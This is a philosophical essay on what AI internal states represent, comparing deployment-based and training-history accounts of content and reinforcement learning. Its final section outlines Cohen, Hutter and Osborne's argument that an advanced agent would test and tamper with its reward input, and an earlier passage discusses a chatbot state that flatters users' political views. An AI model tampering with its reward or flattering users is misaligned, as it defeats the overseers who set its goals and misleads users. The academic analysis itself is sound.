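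Hurshman's *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) argues, on Williams's summary, that engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components of an opaque network work, so those components have no functions that derive from intentions. If that is right, rejecting premise 3 achieves very little, because the chatbot's purpose could concern Poland without giving any state inside it the function of representing Poland.

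Williams replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in the concrete form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't conceive of these structures, but Williams thinks that the minerals still had the function of forming them, since this is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted the concrete for. Likewise, engineers who deploy a system for a purpose can indirectly give a component a function without knowing what the component does.

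Someone on Hurshman's side could say that the minerals merely had a useful effect. To call that effect a function, Williams must show that the minerals were *supposed* to have it. This requirement, normativity, is the first of three he sets for an account of functions in AI. He thinks his account meets it because the whole system is supposed to behave in a certain way, so a component that fails to make its "characteristic contribution" is malfunctioning. The account then also meets the second requirement, misrepresentation, because a component that has the function of carrying information about P misrepresents when it fails to carry it.

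The word "characteristic" is important here. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga repeats a standard objection to theories on which a part's function is whatever it contributes to a larger system. On these theories, a part that contributes nothing has no function, and so can't malfunction. Read literally, Williams's second definition has the same problem. When the flag stays down at 4.5 cm, it isn't helping to keep the robot clear of the wall, so it seems to have no function that it could fail to perform. The best repair is probably to consider other occasions. The flag goes up in time for most walls, so going up in time is its characteristic contribution, which it fails to make in front of the very dark wall.

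This repair doesn't help with a component that has never worked, but perhaps it shouldn't. Artiga points out that an artefact, such as an amulet against the evil eye, can have a function it has never been able to perform. Williams's first definition allows for this. If people use a chatbot to predict lottery numbers, then predicting them is one of its deployment functions. But no component helps by carrying information about next week's draw, so none represents the draw. People's purposes can't give a system content unless one of its components helps to fulfil them.

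The second definition also leaves open whether the flag's content is distal. The flag helps to keep the robot clear of walls by carrying information about the wall, but also by carrying information about the reading, and the definition fits both. A defender can borrow Shea's preference for correlations that explain success on their own, which favours the wall when the task is to stay clear of walls. So the defender still needs a rule like Shea's to make the content distal, even though the purpose makes the task distal. But the defender can drop one of Shea's conditions. On his theory, a one-sensor robot had no task function because stopping wasn't robust enough, whereas Williams asks only what people design, deploy or use the robot to do.

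### Names in a language model's answers

A related argument concerns the sentences that a language model produces. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the view that when ChatGPT writes "Einstein was born in Ulm", the name "Einstein" refers to the man because of what the designers intended, and is not just a string that readers can interpret as referring to him.

The essay argues against an explanation by the philosopher Steffen Koch. On Saul Kripke's picture of names, you can refer to Einstein while knowing almost nothing about him, because you picked up the name from someone who picked it up from someone else, in a chain that leads back to Einstein. Koch thinks language models join such chains through their training texts. People keep a chain going by intending to use the name as others did, and Koch thinks the model's design takes the place of that intention.

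*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training uses the texts as data on which words follow which, not as sentences about anyone. Someone might similarly count the "and"s in books by Kant and Ayer without caring what either of them meant. The essay also cites ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

On this view, the name refers to Einstein because the designers meant the system to answer questions with true sentences, and succeeded. They needn't have had Einstein in mind. The essay's example is a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an e-mail account and receive bank messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. Likewise, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" has no intentions, but it displays a truth because its makers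 designed it to.

This argument is fairly convincing for a chatbot whose developers wanted correct answers. It is weaker for GPT-3, whose proper function, according to Butlin, is only to continue text. The argument is also about outputs. The thermostat's display can be true without any state inside the thermostat representing the temperature in a sense that interests cognitive scientists, so extending the argument from a name on the screen to an activation pattern requires something like Williams's second definition.

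The two positions also differ over how much a system's origin matters. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that an accidental duplicate of a language model would state truths. The example adapts Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man that lightning creates by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses Swampman to ask whether content needs the right historical origin or can also come from, for example, learning, design or a state's role within a system. Williams's definitions are more permissive than the essay on names. If someone found the accidental duplicate and put it to work answering questions, it would have a deployment function from then on, and so could its components.

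### One set of weights, two uses

If present use is enough to fix a system's content, then that content can change when nothing inside the system does. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but nobody retrains the model and for a while hardly anyone hears the news. The model still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This is now wrong as an answer to a question about capitals, but still right as a prediction of how people will finish the sentence.

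A librarian and a linguist have identical copies of the model. The librarian uses hers to answer visitors' questions, and the linguist uses his to predict what people will write. The two copies go through the same internal states. But if a researcher edits both copies' weights so that they answer "Kraków" instead of "Warsaw", the edit repairs the librarian's copy and damages the linguist's. On the deployment view, this is because the state that leads to "Warsaw" represents a fact about Poland in the librarian's copy and a fact about people's writing in the linguist's.

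On this view, the difference in content helps to explain why the librarian's copy failed and the linguist's didn't. Many people will find this hard to accept, because the copies are physically alike and produce the same word. A defender should agree that the difference doesn't help to explain why the word came out, since the weights and the prompt already explain that. But anyone who accepts that the content of a person's concept can depend on how her community uses a word has already accepted that content can vary without an internal difference.

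The problem is harder with a single copy. Suppose the librarian and the linguist read the same answer from the same run. The state behind it is then both correct and mistaken, unless we say that it represents one thing for the librarian and another for the linguist. Williams's first definition seems to favor saying this, because "design, deploy, or use" allows several functions at once without ranking them. This result is tolerable for a tool, but it would be a strange thing to say about someone's belief.

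Butlin's restriction to proper functions avoids the problem, since the librarian's use did nothing to shape the model. If OpenAI trained it only to continue text, her use wouldn't make its states about Poland. The disagreement is about the purpose of attributing content. In 2025 Williams explored using training history to decide which task a model is performing, but in the 2026 abstract he argues that present use serves researchers better. This argument concerns explanatory relevance, the third of his requirements and the only one on which he thinks deployment functions do better than etiological ones. Researchers who study the insides of AI models usually want to predict failures, reduce bad behaviour and make models more useful. He argues that they therefore need to know how components contribute to the tasks people now use the model for, which may differ from the roles that training stabilised.

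That is a good point about repairs, but it fits some failures poorly. Imagine a chatbot with an internal state that tracks a user's political opinions and tilts its answers towards them. Its developers didn't want this, and neither do its users, who want accurate answers. The state doesn't help the chatbot answer accurately, so it has no deployment function of carrying information about opinions, and on this account it doesn't represent them. But a researcher trying to stop the flattery would naturally say that the state does represent the user's opinions, and that the problem is how well it does so. Williams could look for another purpose the state serves, such as adapting explanations to the reader. If there isn't one, an account based on what training reinforced would handle this case better.

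### Whose content is it?

Deployment functions supply derived content, like a road sign's. Philosophers call content derived when it depends on someone else's thoughts or purposes, and original when it doesn't.

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) adopts Millikan's point that minds, unlike signs, can't get their content from persons, since that would lead to a regress. Theories like Dretske's try to stop this regress with natural functions that aren't relative to anybody. A network whose states get their content from its users' purposes seems to be more like a sign than a mind in this respect. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) gives a different reason to doubt that the content is the machine's own. It holds that people give a model's outputs their meaning by taking them up into practices of use and justification.

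A defender can accept the label. The regress is a problem for explaining how content first arose, and a defender whose theory is about artefacts can leave that to biology. Evolution and learning would account for what people's thoughts are about, and people's purposes would then account for what their machines' states are about. The drawback is that "represents" would have a different basis in a robot than in a frog.

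Derived content also needn't be stipulated. A town council can change what a road sign means by voting on it, but no vote could make a component that tracks Polish geography represent rainfall, because the component doesn't help with any task by carrying information about rainfall. Researchers have to find out by experiment what a component contributes, and the people whose purposes matter may not know the answer, just as the Romans didn't know why their concrete worked.

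A system with derived content can also have original content. Artiga wants a theory of functions without a sharp line between biology and artefacts, and he mentions domesticated animals among the intermediate cases. People breed and train guide dogs to lead their owners safely past kerbs, but a guide dog's perception of a kerb is its own. The purposes of breeders and trainers add to functions that the dog would have anyway. If trained networks are like the dog in this respect, the objection that their content is derived is much weaker, but we can't establish that they are from the purposes of their designers and users alone.

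### When nobody has a purpose beyond the sensor

Sometimes a sensor-level specification covers everything an engineer wants. She might want only to check that her circuit trips at 100, and point the robot at a wall because there happens to be one in the room. If the robot stops 4 cm from a dark wall, it hasn't failed by her standard. On the deployment view, the flag then has no content about walls, which seems right.

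Other cases are less clear. Suppose a bank runs a contest to predict the last column of a table from the others, with the column headings removed. The rows describe card payments and the last column marks the fraudulent ones, but the contestants don't know this. The winner wanted the prize and thought only about the numbers. If her purpose is the only one that counts, her network's states are at most about patterns in rows. Once the bank runs the network on live payments, some of those states can be about payments, though the weights haven't changed. One could also argue that they were about payments all along, because the bank set up the contest to get a fraud detector.

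A student might find the bank's table of payments online, years after the bank has closed, and train a network on it just to watch the score go up. The numbers still came from real payments, and the network may have learned real differences between honest customers and thieves. But nobody designed, deployed or used it to do anything about payments, so the deployment view gives it no content about them. Anyone who still thinks its states are about payments has to find the reason in something other than people's purposes, most obviously in what training did to the network.

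## The view that training history supplies distal content

The student who trained a network on the bank's old table had no purpose that concerned payments. But the bank's investigators had checked those payments and marked the fraudulent ones, and training strengthened the connections that helped the network pick out the marked rows. Suppose a state in the network responds to rows that came from thieves because doing so reduced the network's errors. If content depends on etiological functions, that history might be enough to make the state about fraud. This account denies premise 2 of the argument from the specification, that an artefact has only the functions its designers gave it.

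### How learning puts an indicator to work

Dretske found no clear misrepresentation in his magnet-steered bacterium, but he thought learning could make clear misrepresentation possible. Suppose a young jay has a visual state that occurs when it sees orange and black wings. At first the state has no effect on what the jay eats. Then the jay eats a poisonous butterfly with such wings and gets sick, and from then on the state makes it turn away.

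On Dretske's account, learning recruits a state C that already indicates some condition F, giving C control over a movement because C indicates F. C thereby acquires the function of indicating F, and so it represents F. When a jay has learned to avoid poisonous butterflies by their wings, a harmless butterfly with similar wings can set off the same state. The jay then misses a meal, and the state misrepresents the butterfly as poisonous.

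The word "because" was less central in Dretske's earlier theory. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe that theory as the view that a state represents what it carries information about at the end of a learning period. Later false alarms can then count as errors. The recruitment account doesn't need an end date for learning, but it does need a fact about which condition explains the recruitment. In the jay's case, the poison was in the butterfly and not in the pattern on the jay's retina, which is a reason to choose the butterfly.

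### What one step of training does

A simple network can show what recruitment might look like in a machine. Suppose a robot has two internal units. Unit u is 1 when the infrared reading has reached 100 and 0 otherwise, and unit v is 1 when the battery is warm. The robot's tendency to stop is

y = a·u + b·v

where a and b are connection strengths, both 0.2 at the start. For each situation the trainer supplies a target t, which is 1 if the robot should stop and 0 if it shouldn't. The loss, L = ½(y − t)², measures how far off the robot was. A step of gradient training changes each connection in the direction that lowers the loss:

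change in a = −η·∂L/∂a = η·(t − y)·u

The learning rate η, set here to 0.5, controls the step size. The rule for b is the same, with v in place of u.

Suppose the robot is first near a white wall with a cool battery, so that u = 1, v = 0 and y = 0.2, while the target is 1. The connection a grows by 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, to 0.6, and b doesn't change because v is inactive. The robot is then in the open with a warm battery, so that u = 0, v = 1 and t = 0, and b shrinks by 0.1, to 0.1. After these two steps, the unit that correlates with walls has more control over the motors and the unit that correlates with warm batteries has less, although the trainer supplied two targets and made no decision about either unit.

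Selection here operates through the product (t − y)·u, which is nonzero only when the unit was active and the output was wrong. Every change in a connection therefore results from what a unit was doing on a particular occasion. In a deeper network, the same procedure also adjusts the weights that feed each unit, so training builds indicators as well as recruiting them. In the jay's case, by contrast, the indicator existed before it was recruited.

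Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection. Weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist, as traits that improve fitness do, and the role of a weight configuration in minimising the loss determines its function. One important difference they note is that mutations are random, while training pushes weights towards lower loss. They don't think this matters to teleosemantics, because both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. That seems right, since an animal's learning isn't random either, and Dretske's account was about learning. The more worrying difference is in what each process rewards, because frogs must catch flies to survive, while the formula uses only t, y and u.

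The training-history view can explain how a state that nobody wanted has distal content, which an appeal to people's purposes can't. The chatbot discussed earlier has an unwanted state that tilts its answers towards the user's political opinions. If the people who rated its answers during training tended to prefer agreement, then training strengthened this state because it tracked the user's opinions. On this view, the state therefore has the function of carrying information about those opinions, and a researcher who says that it represents them is right.

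If training history supplies content, the states of the librarian's and the linguist's copies of a language model also have the same content, whatever the two people use them for. The same training produced the weights of both copies.

### The vector grounding argument

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply this way of thinking to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in its final form in February 2026. They ask whether a model that has learned only from text can have states about things outside language, independently of how people interpret its output. The link between a representation and the thing it is about is what they call referential grounding. They distinguish it from looser uses of "grounding", such as a word's links to other words or to sensory states, which connect representations only to one another. A system's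 internal state has referential grounding, they argue, if

- it stands in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world; and
- a history of selection has given it the function of carrying this information.

The first condition is easier to meet. People write about floods and elections because they happen, so text carries information about them that a model can learn in training. The chain from these events to the model is long, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still think about it, thanks to other people's testimony. They concede that a language model's complete dependence on such chains makes it substantially different from an animal.

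For the second condition, they distinguish a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. Its proximate function is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on text. An ultimate function is something the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately.

Their main argument concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In their simplified example, judges see pairs of answers and prefer the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Internal states that carry information about the relevant facts help to produce preferred answers, so training retains them because they carry that information. They then have a function that depends on how the world is. This doesn't require the model to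 be accurate. A prey animal's alarm state still represents predators even if it usually goes off when none are present, and a chatbot that makes things up can likewise misrepresent the facts.

The philosopher Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a system has states about the world, since it isn't why language models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they never meant fine-tuning to explain the models' abilities. Simple organisms can have states about the world, and a system can produce impressive output without having any.

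Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model only predicts text. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model that infers the situation behind a text needs fewer parameters than one that memorises all the descriptions. This pushes training towards states that track situations. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers found states inside it that match the position on the board and affect which moves it predicts. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to have this effect only in limited domains. They also suggest that examples in a prompt can briefly give a model's states functions concerning the world, even though its weights don't change.

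On their account, a model that takes in images still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. A model with a body needs it too. If engineers connect a language model to a robot but never train it on what the robot does, the model's states gain no new content from the robot's movements. A state does gain new content if training retains it because it helped the robot's actions succeed, which may happen in recent models that learn to turn images and instructions into movements.

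### Would a state that tracked only the signal have done as well?

The formula for a gradient step has no term for a wall. If the network received the same inputs and targets from a file, with no wall present, its connections would end up with exactly the same strengths. Because training depends only on these numbers, it would seem to reinforce a state that tracked only the signal just as much as a state that tracked the world. If so, training can't have favoured tracking the world, and the function it conferred is to track the sensor signal.

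The natural reply is that the state lowered the loss *because* it tracked the world. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest that modelling physics could be an efficient way to predict the words in a physics textbook. Whether this is enough to give the state distal content depends on which other explanations the "because" rules out.

Take the near-far robot, whose sensor is right about the wall 90% of the time. Give it a second sensor that is equally reliable and makes independent errors, and train the robot to predict the second reading from the first. This is like predicting the next token, in that one signal goes in, another serves as the target, and the world lies behind both. The best the robot's internal state M can do is copy the first reading. M then matches the target when both sensors are right or both are wrong, which happens

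0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the time. Shea's practical check asks how success would change if M followed each candidate more closely.

| What M follows perfectly | How often M matches the target |
|---|---|
| The first reading (as it already does) | 82% |
| The wall | 90% |
| The second reading | 100% |

M already follows its input perfectly, so training cannot improve it in that respect, but the loss would fall if M followed the wall more closely. Training can achieve this if the robot has three input sensors instead of one. A state that follows the majority of the three is right about the wall 97.2% of the time and matches the target about 87.8% of the time, compared with 86.4% and about 79.1% for a state that indicates "near" whenever any of the three does.

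The first of these states perfectly tracks "most sensors read near", but any state perfectly tracks whatever combination of inputs triggers it, so this doesn't show that the state tracks only its inputs. Training settled on this combination rather than another because a majority of near readings correlates more closely with the presence of the wall. The reason training produced the state can therefore favor the wall over the input signal as its content.

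It does less well against the target. A state that followed the second reading perfectly would have no loss, and its correlation with that reading would explain its success without reference to the wall. But the second sensor's errors in this example are random, so the robot cannot predict them from its inputs, and the closest it can get to following the target is to follow the wall. Random errors in the targets are therefore fairly harmless to distal content.

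Systematic errors in the training labels are a worse problem for this view. Suppose the bank's investigators marked every payment made abroad at night as fraudulent, though 20 of these were honest, and marked the rest of the 1,000 payments in the table correctly. A state that tracked theft would disagree with the marks on those 20 rows, while a state that tracked the marks would disagree on none. Training can find the second state because the table includes each payment's time and country. When the student's network flags an honest traveller, it could be misrepresenting her as a thief or correctly representing how the investigators would have marked her. Training reinforced tracking the marks more than tracking theft, because tracking the marks did better wherever the two differed.

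The same difficulty affects the argument from fine-tuning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* takes factual accuracy to be the norm that selects the model's states. But the update depends on which answer the judges preferred, and their instructions affect the weights only through those preferences. If the judges share a mistaken belief, training rewards the model for repeating it, even if they were told to reward only the truth. A model trained on their errors may still have gone wrong, because the judges were supposed to reward the truth. But this standard depends on what people wanted from the training, so the content is again partly derived.

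The 2026 paper *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a related objection about selection history. It concludes that states in pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects these states towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and annotations. A state that represented those beliefs would still have distal content, because beliefs are not tokens or anything else at the model's input surface, though they are one step nearer to the model than the facts they are about.

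Othello-GPT is a poor test of whether a model can represent something beyond the text it receives. If a transcript is accurate, the moves and the rules together determine the board position. A state that tracks the position therefore also tracks a complicated property of the list of moves, and no accurate game could separate the two. The model's states may be very good evidence that it found an abstract pattern without being evidence that it represents the board itself.

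Records with errors would make a better test. If someone watching a real game writes down one move wrongly, the players still carry on from the actual position, so some of their later moves will look odd, or even illegal, given the transcript. A model that inferred the actual position would predict those moves better than one that treated the transcript as correct. If training on many such records produced a state that did this, it would have selected for tracking the board over tracking the recorded moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière think pre-training is most likely to succeed in tidy domains such as games, but for distal content in particular, the untidiness of ordinary text may be an advantage.

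A defender of training history can point out that animals also learn from signals. The jay learned from feeling sick, without detecting poison as such. If learning from a signal always limited content to that signal, the jay's state would be about an upset stomach, and Dretske's account would fail in the case it was meant for. The usual solution is to appeal to evolution. Jays get sick after eating poison because ancestors that got sick and learned from it survived, so evolution gave the teaching signal a function that concerns poison.

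The targets in a training set also have a history, which leads back to people. Investigators labeled the payments in order to catch thieves, and judges rated the answers in order to make a chatbot truthful. Training history can explain how particular states came to have functions that nobody chose for them, which the deployment view did not need to explain. But where the teaching signal is a human verdict, the most direct way to argue that a state represents something beyond the verdict is to appeal to the purpose for which someone gave it.

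### Borrowed connections

Florin Cojocariu, a master's student at the University of Bucharest, argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026) that this dependence defeats the vector grounding argument. Cojocariu says teleosemantics owes its credibility to cases involving animals without language. A frog whose fly detector responds to shadows goes hungry, so selection directly tests the detector's connection to flies. Training, by contrast, tests a language model for linguistic adequacy. On Cojocariu's account, the model's history of selection "borrows its world-connection from human raters", and its causal link to the things it writes about is only inherited.

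This is partly right, since a chatbot is penalized for a false answer only if the answer also displeases a judge. However, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the connection runs through people. They deny that this matters, because they are asking whether a state has content of its own, not how it got that content. People also get most of what they know about uranium from others.

Teaching by approval can't be the whole problem either. A shepherd trains a sheepdog partly by praise, and we don't conclude that the dog's perception of a sheep is about the shepherd's opinions. But the dog can see the sheep for itself, while a language model trained on text and ratings depends on people for both its inputs and its targets. Cojocariu's criticism is forceful because of this combination. It has less force against a robot whose training depends on whether it actually picked up the cup.

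Cojocariu also holds the more radical view that organisms achieve grounding through experience. On this view, a cat hunting a mouse is connected to the mouse without representing it, and words get their reference by coordinating with such connections. A language model has only the public patterns of word use, so no test conducted in language could show that it has more than mastery of them.

Someone who accepts all this has to deny that either the frog's state or the chatbot's has content. The complaint about borrowed connections requires less, because a teleosemanticist can agree that the frog represents flies and still doubt that judges' ratings play the same role for a chatbot that flies play for a frog.

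### Looking to where learning is heading

Cameron Buckner's forward-looking theory of content tries to avoid relying on standards of success from outside the agent. He thinks that theories like Dretske's, which look back to evolution or past learning, have trouble giving states determinate contents while leaving room for misrepresentation. On Buckner's theory, content depends on the agent's own ability to discover from failed predictions that it has misrepresented something, and to use those failures to represent the same thing better in future. Roughly, a state represents whatever the agent's learning is making it track better, even if it doesn't track that thing well yet.

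A version of the one-sensor robot that can learn might predict, when it raises its flag, that it will touch the wall after rolling forwards another 10 cm. This is correct in front of a white wall. In front of the wall with reflectance 0.5, the flag goes up at about 7.1 cm, so the robot hits the wall nearly 3 cm early. It uses this failure to adjust when it raises the flag, perhaps by giving more weight to an echo sensor. As it learns, it gets closer to raising the flag 10 cm from any wall. So the flag was already about the wall's distance when it went up late, and it was wrong. If the flag had been about a sensor reading of 100, the robot would have had no error to correct.

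A robot that learns from bumps and a count of its wheel turns has an advantage over one trained on ratings, because it finds its own mistakes. But it finds them through these signals, so its learning could be described as improving its predictions of the signals. As in the calculation with two sensors, if errors in the bump signal are random, improving the predictions is in practice the same as tracking the wall better. But if the errors are systematic, the robot will learn to predict them too.

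The theory also makes content depend on what a system has yet to learn. A robot that lives among white walls is never surprised, so nothing pushes its learning in any direction. One can ask what it *would* learn among darker walls, but then one has to specify which other surroundings count. Developers usually fix a chatbot's weights before people use it, and such a chatbot could at most correct itself within a conversation, for instance when a user points out that its last answer contradicts an earlier one. The original robot, which only compares a reading with a threshold, can't correct itself at all, so on Buckner's theory its flag probably has no content.

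### Weights without a history

If history fixes content, two systems can be physically identical and differ completely in what they represent. Davidson's example is Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a man, created by chance. Swampman walks home and greets the original man's wife by name, but he has never met her and has no evolutionary history. Theories that derive all content from history imply that, when he first appears, he isn't thinking about her or about anything else. Many people think this refutes such theories.

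Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the equivalent for a language model, an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained chatbot. The network gives the same answers to every question, but they hold that none of its states represents anything, since no process has made some of its outputs successes and others failures. Even brief training would begin to give its states functions. They also imagine a model that has been trained only to predict text but by chance has the fine-tuned chatbot's weights. Its states have whatever content pre-training can supply, but lack the content that the chatbot's states got from fine-tuning.

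A researcher who had both models could compare the files number by number and find no difference. That seems a serious drawback for a theory that is supposed to help explain behaviour. The defence is that inspecting the weights could never reveal a standard of correctness, just as inspecting the parts of Shea's earthquake-built machine could not. The difficulty arises only when the weights match by coincidence, because a copied file has its weights as a result of the original's training.

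Untrained weights need not arise by coincidence. An engineer could type a = 1 and b = 0 into the robot by hand. Unit u would then have no etiological function from training, but it could still get a function from her purposes. Something similar happened when a researcher edited a model to answer "Kraków" instead of "Warsaw". No training rewarded the new answer, although training did shape the states around it. A theory that relied on training alone would imply that the hand-set robot represents nothing while a trained robot with the same connections represents a wall, which is hard to believe.

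One response is to drop history and ask what a state contributes now. This has some appeal for animals, because a state that currently helps an animal find food helps keep it alive. A network has nothing that corresponds as clearly to staying alive, so the standard of success has to come from somewhere else. If it comes from the people who use the network, the state's content is derived. If it comes from the state's present behaviour, the state can never be wrong. The robot's flag now goes up whenever the reading reaches 100, so by that standard it would be correct in front of the darker wall.

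## Agents trained by reward: goals about the world or about the signal

Reinforcement learning offers another possible standard of success, because it trains a system on what happens after the system acts. At each step the learner receives an observation and produces an action, then receives a number, called the reward, and its next observation. Training makes an action more likely if it tends to increase total reward, including reward that arrives many steps later. A robot trained this way can do badly by getting little reward, even if nobody judges its stops. But the reward is itself a signal, so it isn't obvious that this standard depends on anything beyond the robot's inputs.

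### What the loop adds

Butlin compares AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, with DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. In AlexNet's supervised training, each image came with the correct label, and the network's answer had no effect on which image came next. DQN's training did not supply the correct joystick moves, and each move it made affected what appeared on the screen next. To do well, it had to learn to reach situations from which it could score. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and argues that it makes DQN an agent, while AlexNet merely performs a function.

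DQN uses a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, the method adjusts this estimate in the direction of

R + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and a′ is the action that looks best there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose our robot starts 20 cm from a white wall and rolls forwards 5 cm at a time. Reaching 10 cm earns a reward of 1 and turning away earns 0.1, and either one ends the run. γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero, and each update adds half of the quantity above. On the first run, rolling from 20 cm to 15 cm earns nothing, so the estimate for that move stays at zero. Rolling from 15 cm to 10 cm earns 1, so the estimate for that move rises to 0.5. On the second run, the first roll still earns nothing, but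 the move that follows it now has an estimate of 0.5. The first roll's estimate therefore rises by half of 0.9 × 0.5, to about 0.23, which is already above 0.1, the most that turning away can earn.

The robot in this example receives sensor readings of 25, 44 and 100, not distances, along with a reward that a program can calculate from those readings. An engineer could therefore specify the whole problem in terms of inputs and outputs. The later consequences that Butlin emphasises are effects on the system's later inputs, which are also sensor readings.

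Still, unlike a file of labelled rows, the loop needs a wall, or a program that simulates one, to respond to the robot's actions. Butlin relies on etiological functions here, so what matters is why training strengthened the robot's tendency to roll forwards. Rolling forwards brought the robot closer to the wall, which raised the reading and led to the reward. Getting closer to the wall is as much a part of this causal history as the rise in the reading.

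However, it comes into the history as a means of getting the reward, so Neander's asymmetry of means and ends, which favoured the worm over the retinal pattern, here seems to favour the signal. This suggests that the robot's goal could be about the signal while some of its other states are about the world. Someone who works only for the money still has to know where the office is, and a robot whose goal concerned only its reward might likewise need states about the wall to get it. Butlin does not draw this conclusion, because his paper is about agency and leaves representation aside.

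Whether a reward learner has such states depends partly on its algorithm. R-Max, another of Butlin's examples, keeps a table of which state it expects after each action and looks several steps ahead before it chooses. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that search forwards through a model in this way are capable of what we can reasonably call acting for reasons. Monte Carlo control, by contrast, just averages the total reward that followed each action over many runs. It learns from the consequences of its actions without storing what they are. So training can be sensitive to effects in the world without producing a system that represents them.

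Even R-Max's table could consist entirely of readings. One row might record that rolling forwards after a reading of 25 gives a reading of 44, which is true in front of a white wall but not in front of a darker one.

### Piccinini's argument from feedback

Piccinini (2022) argues in *Situated Neural Representations* that acting and checking the results makes content distal, and failures like this are central to his argument. He writes mainly about nervous systems. On his account, a brain builds a simulation of the body and its surroundings, uses it to guide behaviour, and updates it from sensory signals and copies of its own motor commands.

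When an animal acts, different links in the causal chain change in different ways. If you move your eyes across a flower, its image slides over your retina, but the flower stays where it is. Piccinini argues that a system trying to improve its predictions and actions must therefore extract the regularities of external things, which it might have to interact with, and discard those that belong only to the image.

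For example, a reading of 25 on the robot's sensor could come from a white wall 20 cm away or from a wall with reflectance 0.5 about 14 cm away. If the robot rolls forwards 5 cm, the reading rises to 44 in the first case and to about 60 in the second. The robot could not predict which from a state that registered only the original 25. But it could roll a little, measure how quickly the reading climbs, and form a state that distinguishes a near, dark wall from a distant, white one. It could then use that state to predict how the next roll will change the reading.

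Piccinini explains misrepresentation in a similar way. An animal that takes a horse for a cow on a dark night will expect the thing to moo, and to look more like a cow as it gets closer. When enough feedback fits a horse better, a properly working system will switch to its horse representation. The cow representation was a mistake because it made worse predictions than another representation the system already had. Buckner also appeals to failed predictions, but he considers what the system's learning is heading towards, whereas Piccinini compares the representations it has now.

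The worry about Buckner's theory applies here too. Because the robot tests its predictions against further readings, its new state might just represent a pattern in readings and wheel turns over time. Piccinini's best answer is that the system has to act, and animals eat bugs, not retinal images of bugs. This answer relies on the animal's needs as well as on feedback. Piccinini's theory includes these needs, since he takes biological functions to be stable contributions to organisms' goals of survival, development, reproduction and helping others.

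A robot has no such goals. On Piccinini's theory, artefacts have functions because they contribute to the goals of the organisms that build and use them. If we apply his argument to the robot, feedback can explain how it came to have a state that tracks the wall across many different sensor readings, but we may still need its makers' purposes to explain why the wall matters.

Piccinini says little about which artefacts have distal content, but he compares how they learn with how animals learn. Networks that learn by predicting one part of their data from another usually get no feedback about the effects of their actions, and most don't act through a body. Reinforcement learning is closer to animal learning, but he describes four differences. Artificial learners are so slow that they usually have to practise in simulated worlds. Animals have their own evaluative signals, they have several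 kinds of these, and they must learn to interpret signals from others, such as a parent's "yes". He concludes only that his account hints at what artefacts would need to acquire basic cognitive abilities like those of animals. By that standard, a robot that learns through its own body in real time is a better candidate than DQN, and DQN is a better candidate than AlexNet.

*From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2022) argues, against philosophers who want cognitive science to do without representations, that research on motor control using reinforcement learning allows a representational interpretation. This argument leaves open how far out in the world the represented conditions lie.

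### Two models of where reward comes from

A child who hears "yes" can wonder what the parent is approving of, and a very capable artificial agent might face the same question about its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations can never distinguish the message from what the message refers to.

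Michael Cohen explains the argument with an example in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always an accurate measure of how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent could explain its past rewards with either of two models:

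- The distal model: the reward equals the number on the box.
- The proximal model: the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

Cohen borrowed these names from the philosophical problem of distal content. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two models predict the same rewards. An agent that starts out 90% confident in the distal model should still be 90% confident after a thousand such rewards, because both models predicted every reward equally well.

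The agent could test the two models by putting a piece of paper with "1" written on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, the proximal model predicts 1, and the agent gets 1. No experiment could favor the distal model over the proximal one, because the reward always arrives through the camera.

Cohen doesn't claim that every reward learner would get this far. In the interview, he relies on four assumptions about a very advanced agent and its situation:

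- It forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it recognises when information is worth having.
- It does not start out considering the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
- Experiments that would separate the models are fairly cheap.

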